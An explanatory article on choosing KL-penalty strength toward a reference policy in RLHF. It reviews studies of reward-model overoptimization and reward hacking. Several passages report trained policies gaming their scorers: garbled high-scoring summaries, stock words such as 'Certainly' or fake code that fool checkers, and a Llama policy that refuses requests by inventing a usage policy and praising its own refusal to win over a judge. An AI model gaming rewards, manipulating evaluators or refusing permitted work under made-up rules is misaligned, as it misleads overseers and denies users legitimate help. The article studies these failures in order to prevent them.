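# Choosing regularization strength toward a reference policy when reward error is unknown

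## What does regularizing toward a reference policy mean?

Regularizing toward a reference policy means training a machine-learning system to earn a high score while penalizing it for behaving differently from an earlier version that the developer trusts. The penalty is a precaution, because the score is rarely a perfect measure of what the developer wants, and a system that maximizes a faulty score can behave badly.

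The technique is best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model on scores derived from people's judgements of its answers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated the technique early on with GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Lambert writes in *Regularization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that most implementations include such a penalty as of 2026.

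### Policies, rewards and reward models

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy that gives every possible response some probability, with the prompt as the situation and the whole response as the action. The reference policy is the trusted starting point. In RLHF, it is usually the model after initial training on examples of good answers, just before reinforcement learning.

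The true reward is what developers want to maximize. Nobody can write it as a formula for a task such as summarizing a text well, so developers train on a proxy reward, an imperfect score that stands in for it. The proxy usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built their reward model in the typical way. They asked labellers which of two summaries of the same Reddit post was better and collected about 65,000 comparisons. They then fitted a network so that the gap between two scores predicted the labeller's choice. The standard statistical model of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) also uses. Under this model, a response that scores 1 higher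 than its rival should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 higher should win about 95%.

Reward error is the proxy reward minus the true reward for a given response. Some error is unavoidable. Stiennon and colleagues note that their reward model had limited capacity and was trained on a small number of comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other human judges preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

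In a small example of what such an error can do, there is one prompt, a long forum post to summarize, and only three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bland summary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good summary | 0.09 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Garbled summary | 0.01 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The reference policy nearly always produces the bland summary, which has little value. The reward model scores the bland and good summaries correctly but makes a large error on one other response, which the reference policy almost never produces.

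Training a policy against a reward model can produce garbled text that scores highly. When Stiennon and colleagues deliberately trained a policy too hard against one of their reward models, its summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics was "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and long-term unemployment were similar, and most ended in a misspelt plea for help.

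### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To charge for departures, a developer needs a measure of them. The standard one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Write π₀(y) for the probability of response y under the reference policy and π(y) for its probability under the trained policy. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln[ π(y) / π₀(y) ],

where the sum runs over all responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

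In the example, a policy that always gave the bland summary would be only ln(1/0.90), or about 0.1 nats, from the reference, because the reference already gives that summary 90% of the time. A policy that always gave the garbled summary would be ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats, away, the largest distance possible for a policy over these three responses. A policy therefore moves much further from the reference by making a rare response common than by making a common response more common.

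KL divergence is not a true distance, as Lambert notes, though practitioners often call it "KL distance". One reason is that its value changes if you swap the two policies. RLHF normally averages over responses from the trained policy, as in the formula above, so the penalty applies to what that policy produces.

### The objective and its solution

The KL-regularized objective puts the two quantities together. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

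(expected proxy reward under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The regularization strength β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. In the example, at β = 1, the reference policy has an expected proxy reward of 0.12 and no penalty. A policy that always gave the garbled summary would have a proxy reward of 3 and a penalty of 4.6, for a net of −1.6. The best policy lies somewhere between these two policies.

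There is an exact formula for it:

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z,

where r(y) is the proxy reward of response y and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, take each reference probability, multiply it by the exponential of the proxy reward divided by β, and rescale.

To prove the formula, call its policy π₁. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln[ π₁(y) / π₀(y) ] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π₁) for any policy π. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π₁, so π₁ is the unique maximizer. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the result from the same fact, that KL divergence cannot be negative. It also traces the formula's history. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists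 arrived at it in the 2000s, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it on their own.

At β = 1 the three multipliers are 1, e and e³, or about 1, 2.7 and 20. The reference probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become 0.90, 0.245 and 0.201, which add up to 1.346. Dividing by that total gives 0.669, 0.182 and 0.149. The divergence is 0.33 nats, the expected proxy reward is 0.63, and the net value of the objective is 0.30.

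Under this formula, only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt affect the policy. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the solution unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues show. The formula also makes the effect of β depend on the scale of the reward. If a developer multiplies both the scores and β by ten, the policy stays the same. A value of β copied from one project to another therefore carries little information unless both have put their rewards on a common scale. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on responses from the reference model.

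Finding Z for a real language model would require summing over all possible responses, which is infeasible, so training only approaches the solution. The program samples a response and subtracts its log-probability under the reference from its log-probability under the current policy. It then subtracts β times this difference from the proxy reward and adjusts the policy to make responses with a high net score more likely. After two million samples, the policies of Ziegler and colleagues still earned noticeably less reward than the formula allows at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

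They also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they adjusted β during training until the divergence reached a chosen target. Such a target or ceiling is called a KL budget, K. In the exact solution, choosing K is equivalent to choosing β. In the example, a budget of 0.33 nats gives the same policy as β = 1.

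### What different strengths do in the example

The table below applies the formula at four strengths. The top row is the reference policy, which corresponds to an infinitely high price.

| β | Bland | Good | Garbled | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.823 | 0.136 | 0.041 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.669 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
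| 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.119 | 0.720 | 2.84 | 2.28 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 4.57 | 2.99 | 0.003 |

Proxy reward rises all the way down the table. True reward doubles between the reference and β = 1, then falls far below its starting value by β = 0.25. Researchers call it overoptimization when proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls.

True reward rises and then falls as β decreases because the responses compete for probability. Lowering β makes a response more likely only while its proxy reward is above the policy's current average. At first the average is low, so the good summary, with a score of 1, gains probability and the bland one loses it. The garbled summary's probability grows faster, but it starts so small that it does little harm at first. Once the garbled summary has raised the average above 1, the good summary becomes less likely too. This happens at β ≈ 0.79,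 where true reward peaks at 0.19.

Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a system memorizes its training examples and does worse on new data from the same task. An overoptimized system has improved at the task it was set, but the task was the wrong one. More prompts of the same kind would not help, because the reward model would still give the garbled summary a 3. To study the effect without paying for large numbers of human judgements, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of the true reward and trained policies against weaker copies of it.

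### Four precautions

A KL penalty, the charge described so far, is one of four common ways to keep a policy near its reference.

A trust region limits how far a single training update may move the policy from its previous version. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind much of the early work on RLHF, builds in such a limit. As Gao and colleagues point out, the limit applies to movement from a recent policy, not the initial one, so many permitted updates can still take the policy far from where it started.

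Early stopping means ending training before the proxy reward peaks. Divergence from the reference policy generally grows during training, so a shorter run leaves the policy closer to the reference.

Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The system draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, and the precaution consists in keeping n small. A widely used formula gives the resulting divergence as

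KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Stiennon and colleagues gave it as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It is close to the truth when every single response is so improbable that n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice, which is often a fair description of long texts.

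The formula overestimates the divergence in the three-response example. With n = 4, all four draws are bland with probability 0.90⁴, or 0.656, leaving the system nothing better to pick. It picks the good summary with probability 0.304 and the garbled one with probability 0.039. The actual divergence is 0.22 nats, about a third of what the formula gives. True reward is 0.30, better than any value of β achieves here, which is a first sign that the four precautions are not interchangeable. With n = 1,000, however, the draws almost certainly include the garbled summary, and the system picks it.

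### The missing column

Calculating the best β in the example required the true rewards. A trainer has only the reference policy and the proxy rewards, which are enough to calculate every column of the table of strengths except the last.

Suppose the garbled summary were actually brilliant, unusual in style but worth its score of 3. The reward error would then be zero, and the smallest β in the table would be the best, with a true reward of 2.99. Suppose instead that the summary were harmful, with a true reward of −3. The reference policy would then have a true reward of 0.06, and any training would lower it, to 0.01 at β = 2 and to −0.27 at β = 1. The right decision would be not to train on this reward. The trainer sees the same proxy rewards, divergences and policies in all three cases, but the best β is close to zero in the first, infinite in the second and 0.79 in the original example.

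A developer might want a penalty, with β above zero, even if the reward had no error. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without a penalty, the ideal policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, which would be unwelcome in a language model even with a perfect reward because users also value variety. This is a reason for a minimum β, but it doesn't help much in deciding how far above that minimum to go when the reward may be wrong.

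The mathematics of the objective doesn't determine the regularization strength β either. Korbak and colleagues interpret the solution as a Bayesian update, in which the reference policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence and β controls how much the evidence counts. They concede that this view so far offers limited guidance on choosing such settings. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) studies a setting closer to the trainer's real position, where the true reward function is unknown and may lie outside the class of functions from which the learner builds its estimate. It still treats the regularization strength as a given constant.

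How strongly a trainer should regularize a policy toward its reference depends on the reward error, which the trainer does not know.

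## How does true reward change as the policy moves away from the reference?

In most experiments, true reward first rises as a policy moves away from its reference, then falls. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this curve carefully in language models, and several later studies use their set-up.

### The first measurements

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always preferring the one with the higher gold score, and set aside a tenth for testing. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning with PPO, and recorded the gold score throughout.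 Nearly all the reinforcement learning ran without a KL penalty; they found that adding the penalty acted much like early stopping.

One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times as high and a negative gold score. Among 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many questions. The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgement and makes its own mistakes, such as preferring the pothole to the sponge.

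To describe the average curves, Gao and colleagues measured distance, d, as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy. With the reference policy's gold score set to zero, the gain in gold score was close to

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient a determines how fast true reward improves at first, and b determines how fast further movement erodes that improvement. Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different curves rather than deriving them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the reference, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

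Larger reward models allowed more optimization. As the proxy grew, b fell smoothly in both formulas. In best-of-n sampling, a also changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, while in reinforcement learning a single value of a fitted every proxy size. More training data helped too. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Repeating the same comparisons four times did not help, but using four times as many comparisons did. Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since proposed one.

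Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This comparison covers only two policy sizes.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, and its gold score also began to fall at a larger divergence. A KL limit that is safe for one method therefore cannot be used for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead of KL, though reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold score.

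Lambert describes similar evidence from real human preferences. Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second.

### The cost of missing the peak

The formulas also give the cost of stopping too early or too late. For best-of-n sampling, setting the slope a − 2b·d to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). Let u be the actual distance divided by the best distance. Substituting d = u·a/(2b) into the formula gives

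gain = peak gain × (2u − u²).

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b·ln d. The best distance is therefore e^(a/b − 1), the peak gain is b times that distance, and the same substitution gives

gain = peak gain × u(1 − ln u).

| Distance (best = 1) | KL (best = 1) | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 44% | 60% |
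| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | 9 | −300% | −30% |

A negative share means that the policy has become worse than the reference. Distance is the square root of KL, so a policy at half the best distance has a quarter of the best KL. A developer who stops at a quarter of the best KL keeps 75% to 85% of the available gain, while one who goes to four times the best KL keeps at most 61% and possibly nothing.

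This favours caution when the developer's uncertainty is proportional, for example when the best distance is known only to within a factor of two. It does not for every kind of mistake. In reinforcement learning, overshooting by half the best distance loses 11% of the gain, while undershooting by the same amount loses 15%.

In best-of-n sampling, going far past the best divergence takes a very large number of draws. Suppose the best KL divergence is 4 nats, which takes about 148 draws per response. Half the distance, measured as the square root of KL, corresponds to 1 nat, which takes about six draws and keeps three quarters of the gain in true reward. Twice the distance corresponds to 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws per response. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number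 of training steps, so doubling the length of a run roughly doubles the distance.

The best distance in reinforcement learning is also very sensitive to b, because b sits inside an exponent. Suppose a is three times b, so the best distance is e², or about 7.4. A developer who underestimates b by a quarter will think a is four times b and aim for e³, or about 20, where the formula gives a gain of zero. If a is instead four times b and the developer thinks it is three times b, the policy stops at 7.4 rather than 20 but still keeps 74% of the peak gain.

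Collecting new human feedback during training can move the peak farther from the reference. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances simply add up, the total gain increases by b·d·ln k, and the best distance and the peak gain both become k times as large. They did not test this, and they expect it to fail once the stages become short enough.

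### Why independent error predicts no decline

The simplest account of reward error treats it as random noise. Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and that both are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with mean zero under the reference policy. Write V for the variance of the true reward and E for the variance of the error. A response with proxy reward p then has an expected true reward of

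p × V / (V + E).

If true reward and reward error have equal variance, a response that scores 2 has a true reward of 1 on average. Selecting for high scores therefore favors positive errors as well as quality.

Suppose true reward and proxy error are independent and normally distributed under the reference policy, with variances V and E. The exact solution of the KL-regularized objective reweights the reference by exp(r/β), where r is the proxy reward. This raises the mean proxy reward by (V + E)/β without changing its variance, and the KL divergence from the reference is (V + E)/(2β²) nats. If d is the square root of that divergence, mean proxy reward increases by d × √(2(V + E)), and mean true reward increases by a fraction V/(V + E) of that amount. Both gains are linear in d. True reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, and more slowly than it would without the error, but in this model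 it never declines, however far the policy moves from the reference.

Gao and colleagues prove that the same fraction holds approximately when the error is small and bounded, whatever its shape. Since their gold scores did fall, they conclude that the errors of real reward models must break these assumptions or that something else is also involved. They think independent noise accounts for part of the shortfall in a, while b comes mostly from responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

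Later work often separates the two parts of the error explicitly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a language model judge's score as true reward plus bias plus noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the expected bias. The noise is the harmless Gaussian part of the error. The bias comes from features of the response, such as wordiness or flattery, that a policy can learn to produce.

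### Training directly on preferences

True reward can also decline without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, making preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones, and β again controls how far the policy may move. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC on the Reddit summarization task. They trained open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven values of β for each size. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

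As KL divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell under all three methods. Most runs with a weak penalty did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. Gemma2-2b, trained on a different dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, showed a similar trade-off. The exception was IPO on the largest Pythia model, which showed little or no decline and kept its KL divergence lower.

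Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula. The choice matters when using the table above, because at twice the best distance the reinforcement learning formula leaves 61% of the gain and the quadratic leaves none. These data do not show which is right. The two formulas differ much less at distances below the best one.

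Model size had a stronger effect here than in the earlier work. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and began to decline almost immediately. The two results may be compatible, because in a direct method the policy also serves as the reward model. Enlarging the policy is therefore more like enlarging the proxy reward model, which also delayed the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

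Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to training data that cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses and a training objective that constrains the rest only loosely. Their smallest example has three responses and two comparisons, both between the first and second responses, with opposite results. A policy that splits its probability between those two responses fits the data perfectly well, and so does one that gives nearly all its probability to the third, which appears in neither comparison.

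### Newer models and stronger judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent version of the gold-model experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and their proxies were Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that they had trained to imitate its scores. Some of these proxies gave a score immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. They then trained three policies, of 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps.

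With the judges that scored immediately, proxy scores again rose while gold scores fell. With reasoning judges, policies reached very high gold scores, but their responses revealed overoptimization. A Llama policy had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. The gold judge scored these responses highly even though its instructions included a rule against such manipulation. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark usually judged by GPT-4.1, where the policy won about 90% of creative writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

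A rising gold curve is therefore weak evidence that true reward is rising if the policy can also exploit the gold judge. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might not hold in such cases. They thought their own models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and advised caution in extrapolating to more capable ones.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Arithmetic, code and similar tasks avoid this problem because a program can compute the true reward. Researchers can then train a model with a deliberately faulty checker and track its real success rate. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) did this with sums of long decimal numbers in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The models, from the Qwen and OLMo families, started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with an accurate checker.

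When the checker made random mistakes, learning slowed but true reward ended at a similar level. The same happened when it wrongly rejected correct answers in a common format, since the models learned to avoid the format. Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. When the checker accepted anything containing the word "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic, and true reward rose and then stalled below its normal level. When it accepted anything containing "python", true reward collapsed because the model wrote imitation computer code with made-up output and unlearned how to do the sums.

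The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues also tried one checker that accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one, and another that accepted small errors in only one direction. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse results, apparently because it pushed the model steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

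Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, extended the approach from answers to explanations. A language model had to identify which features of a situation had led an access-control program to allow or block an action. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so they could calculate the correct explanation for each. Training on the exact reward raised true scores from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. Training on a checker that did not penalize irrelevant features lowered true scores to 0.667, although the checker gave the explanations 0.940. In one late response, the policy cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. Training on checkers that merely confused similar features, and so mostly ranked explanations correctly, did no harm. Repeat runs confirmed that the lenient checker lowered true scores, but not by how much.

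*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, finds the same variety. In one case, a model trained with the reward reversed on 40% of questions still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. In another, incomplete software tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems essentially unchanged. Collapse occurred mainly where the policy could learn to get wrong answers accepted. One judge accepted stock openings so readily that 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". The evidence is narrower than the number of studies suggests, since 44 of the 46 that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

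### Where on the KL scale the decline begins

Many of these newer experiments track true reward against training steps. This shows whether true reward fell, but gives little indication of how much KL divergence a policy could reach before true reward declined. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) does plot gold scores against KL for policies and reward models of several sizes, but does not fit a law to them.

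The available KL figures vary widely. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studies training that rewards varied output instead of penalizing departure from a reference. At similar KL values, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had badly overoptimized, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion models had not collapsed.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a model trained on legal reasoning, accuracy fell early, from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL rose only from about 0.001 to 0.007. Those accuracies are based on just 84 questions, but a larger test of 320 confirmed a loss of 43 percentage points by the end of training. The logged KL may understate how far the model had moved, because training software often logs an average per token (a word or piece of a word). If it did so here, the divergence over a complete answer of several hundred tokens would be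 a few nats by step 45.

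## Are a KL penalty, a trust region and early stopping the same precaution?

In an exact calculation, a KL penalty, a trust region and early stopping are equivalent. All three give the solution of the KL-regularized objective for some β, and differ only in how the developer arrives at that β. In real training, they respond differently when the reward changes scale, and two runs can follow different optimization paths, end equally far from the reference policy, and still have different true rewards.

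### A price and a budget

Penalizing KL divergence with coefficient β is equivalent to limiting it to a budget K. Suppose the best policy under the penalty has a divergence of K nats from the reference policy. If another policy within K nats had a higher expected proxy reward, its penalty would be no larger, so it would have been the better policy under the penalty too. The best policy under the penalty is therefore also the best within the budget. Lowering β always moves this policy further from the reference, unless every response has the same score, so each achievable budget corresponds to one value of β.

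A fixed β and a fixed divergence budget behave differently when the rewards change. In the three-response example, doubling all the reward model's scores at β = 1 would raise the divergence from 0.33 to 2.84 nats and lower the true reward, while a budget of 0.33 nats would give the same policy as before. If the garbled summary scored 1 rather than 3, β = 1 would give only 0.07 nats. In a real training run with thousands of prompts, a single β produces a different divergence on each. The divergence would still vary under a cap on the average, because such a cap is equivalent to a single β for all prompts.

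The total divergence of a response is the sum of the divergences at each token, so it also depends on the response's length. The same small change in word choice at each token produces about ten times as many nats in a response ten times as long. Some programs penalize the average per token instead of the total, so a nat in a 1,000-token response counts a tenth as much as a nat in a 100-token one.

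Researchers have tried to adapt β to these differences. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets a separate β for each training example in DPO. It estimates the policy at a slightly higher or lower β by combining the outputs of the current and reference models, which DPO already computes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the reward is the change that earlier training made to a teacher model's log-probabilities. Its scale depends on the teacher's own reward, which the student's trainer cannot observe, so the method adjusts the KL coefficient during training.

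### Adjusting the price to meet a budget

Ziegler and colleagues used a simple controller to hold the divergence near a target. At each step it computes the relative error

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2,

and then replaces β with β × (1 + 0.1 × e).

With a target of 6 nats, a policy at 6.6 nats has a relative error of 0.1, so β rises by 1%. At 9 nats the error is capped, so β rises by 2%, the most one step allows. At that rate, doubling β takes about 35 steps. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" sets the target at 6 nats for training GPT-2 to write vivid descriptions and 10 nats for cheerful text.

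A controller that adjusts β can react too late. In an experiment from *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023), PPO with an adaptive controller began to lose reward partway through training, after the policy had moved far from the original and the penalty had grown until it dominated the reward. *Pixelis* (2026), a paper on visual reasoning, uses a more elaborate rule from industrial control that responds to the current gap between the KL and its target, the accumulated gap, and how fast the gap is changing. Its target is 0.15 nats per token, and β can range from 0.001 to 100.

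A controller solves the problem of scale, but the developer still has to choose the target. If the target is 6 nats, the controller will hold the policy there regardless of how good the reward model is.

### Limits on a single update

Trust regions deal with a different problem, which is error in estimating how a changed policy would perform. Each round of training bases this estimate on responses sampled from the current policy. If the change would make a response 10% more likely, that response counts for 10% more. This works for small changes but is unreliable for large ones, because the samples contain few of the responses that a very different policy would give. In tasks with many steps, the estimate also doesn't account for the different situations a changed policy would reach.

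*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) proves a limit on how much the estimate can overstate the new policy's performance. That performance is at least the estimate minus a constant times the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. Maximizing this lower bound at every update can never make the policy worse, because leaving the policy unchanged is always an option.

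The constant is 4εγ/(1 − γ)², where ε is the most that any single action can do better or worse than the policy's average, and γ is the discount on future rewards. At γ = 0.99 it is almost 40,000 times ε, which would make the updates tiny. The practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore drops the penalty and caps the average divergence of each update at a fixed value, δ.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) prefers a cap here for another reason, which is that it is hard to find one penalty coefficient that works well across problems, or even throughout one problem. The paper's algorithm, PPO, usually uses neither a cap nor a penalty. Instead it uses clipping, which limits the credit for changing the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. If the action was better than average, PPO gives no credit for raising the ratio above 1.2, and if it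 was worse than average, no credit for lowering it below 0.8. Clipping removes the incentive to go further in one update but does not strictly forbid it.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares the options on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 20%, at most 0.74 with a KL penalty on each update, and −0.39 with neither. The last average is negative because, without either restraint, PPO did far worse than a random policy on one task. The simulator supplied the reward in all seven tasks, so the damage came from oversized updates and not from errors in a learned reward model.

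Small updates can still add up to a large movement. Suppose that PPO treats each summary in the three-response example as a single action. If each update multiplied the garbled summary's probability by 1.2, that probability would rise from 1% to more than 50% in 22 updates. A cap of δ nats on the KL of each update also allows large movements. When updates go in a consistent direction, the square roots of their KLs roughly add, so k updates can reach about k² × δ nats. Thirty updates of 0.01 nats each could therefore take the policy about 9 nats from the reference.

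The guarantee of improvement also does not help when the reward is wrong. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates it for language models, as a guarantee that the training objective rises at each update. If the objective favours the garbled summary, guaranteed improvement moves the model steadily towards garbled summaries.

### Early stopping and the strength of the penalty

Early stopping limits the number of updates. Suppose that each update maximizes the proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the previous policy, and that training solves this problem exactly. Each update then multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/λ) and rescales them. After k updates the total multiplier is exp(k × r/λ), which is what a single KL penalty toward the original reference would give with

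β = λ/k.

In the three-response example, two updates at λ = 2 give the same policy as β = 1. Eight updates give the same policy as β = 0.25, which almost always produces the garbled summary. If λ varies between updates, as it would under a fixed cap, the policy still belongs to the same family, with 1/β equal to the sum of 1/λ over the updates. Stopping after a given number of exact updates is therefore a way of choosing β.

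Real updates are inexact, so Gao and colleagues tested directly how KL penalties relate to early stopping. They trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of the same size, using several penalty strengths, and found that the curves of gold score against KL divergence coincided. A stronger penalty acted like early stopping, in that the gold score leveled off sooner but was no higher at any given divergence than in a run without a penalty.

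The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence. Training without one can increase divergence through changes unrelated to the reward, and the penalty discourages such changes. But since the gold score did not improve, the additional proxy reward was all error.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (the training algorithm's settings), most of which they left at their defaults. PPO also limits each update, which indirectly slows movement away from the initial policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

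If the result held generally, a developer could use either a penalty or early stopping, whichever was more convenient. A penalized run settles near its final divergence from the reference policy, while an unpenalized run passes through that divergence, so the developer needs a rule for when to stop it, such as one based on a known bound on the reward error.

### Resetting the reference

More recent evidence suggests that the route can matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) studies reference resets, which periodically replace the reference in the KL penalty with the current policy. Earlier work introduced resets to keep the penalty from outweighing the reward. By the calculation above, k stages at strength β should end at the same policy as a single stage at β/k.

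They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. One run of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model used β = 0.3 and reset its reference every 200 steps. Another used β = 0.06 throughout. After five resets, the two had similar proxy rewards, as the theory predicts, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. No constant β they tried matched it.

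The next table shows how often the gold model preferred each trained model's summary to the one in the dataset. The value of β was tuned separately for each of the two methods.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
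| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets might help only because they relax the penalty gradually. To test this, Ackermann and colleagues kept the original reference and lowered β on a schedule that should have given the same optimal policy at every stage. This did better than a constant β but not as well as resets.

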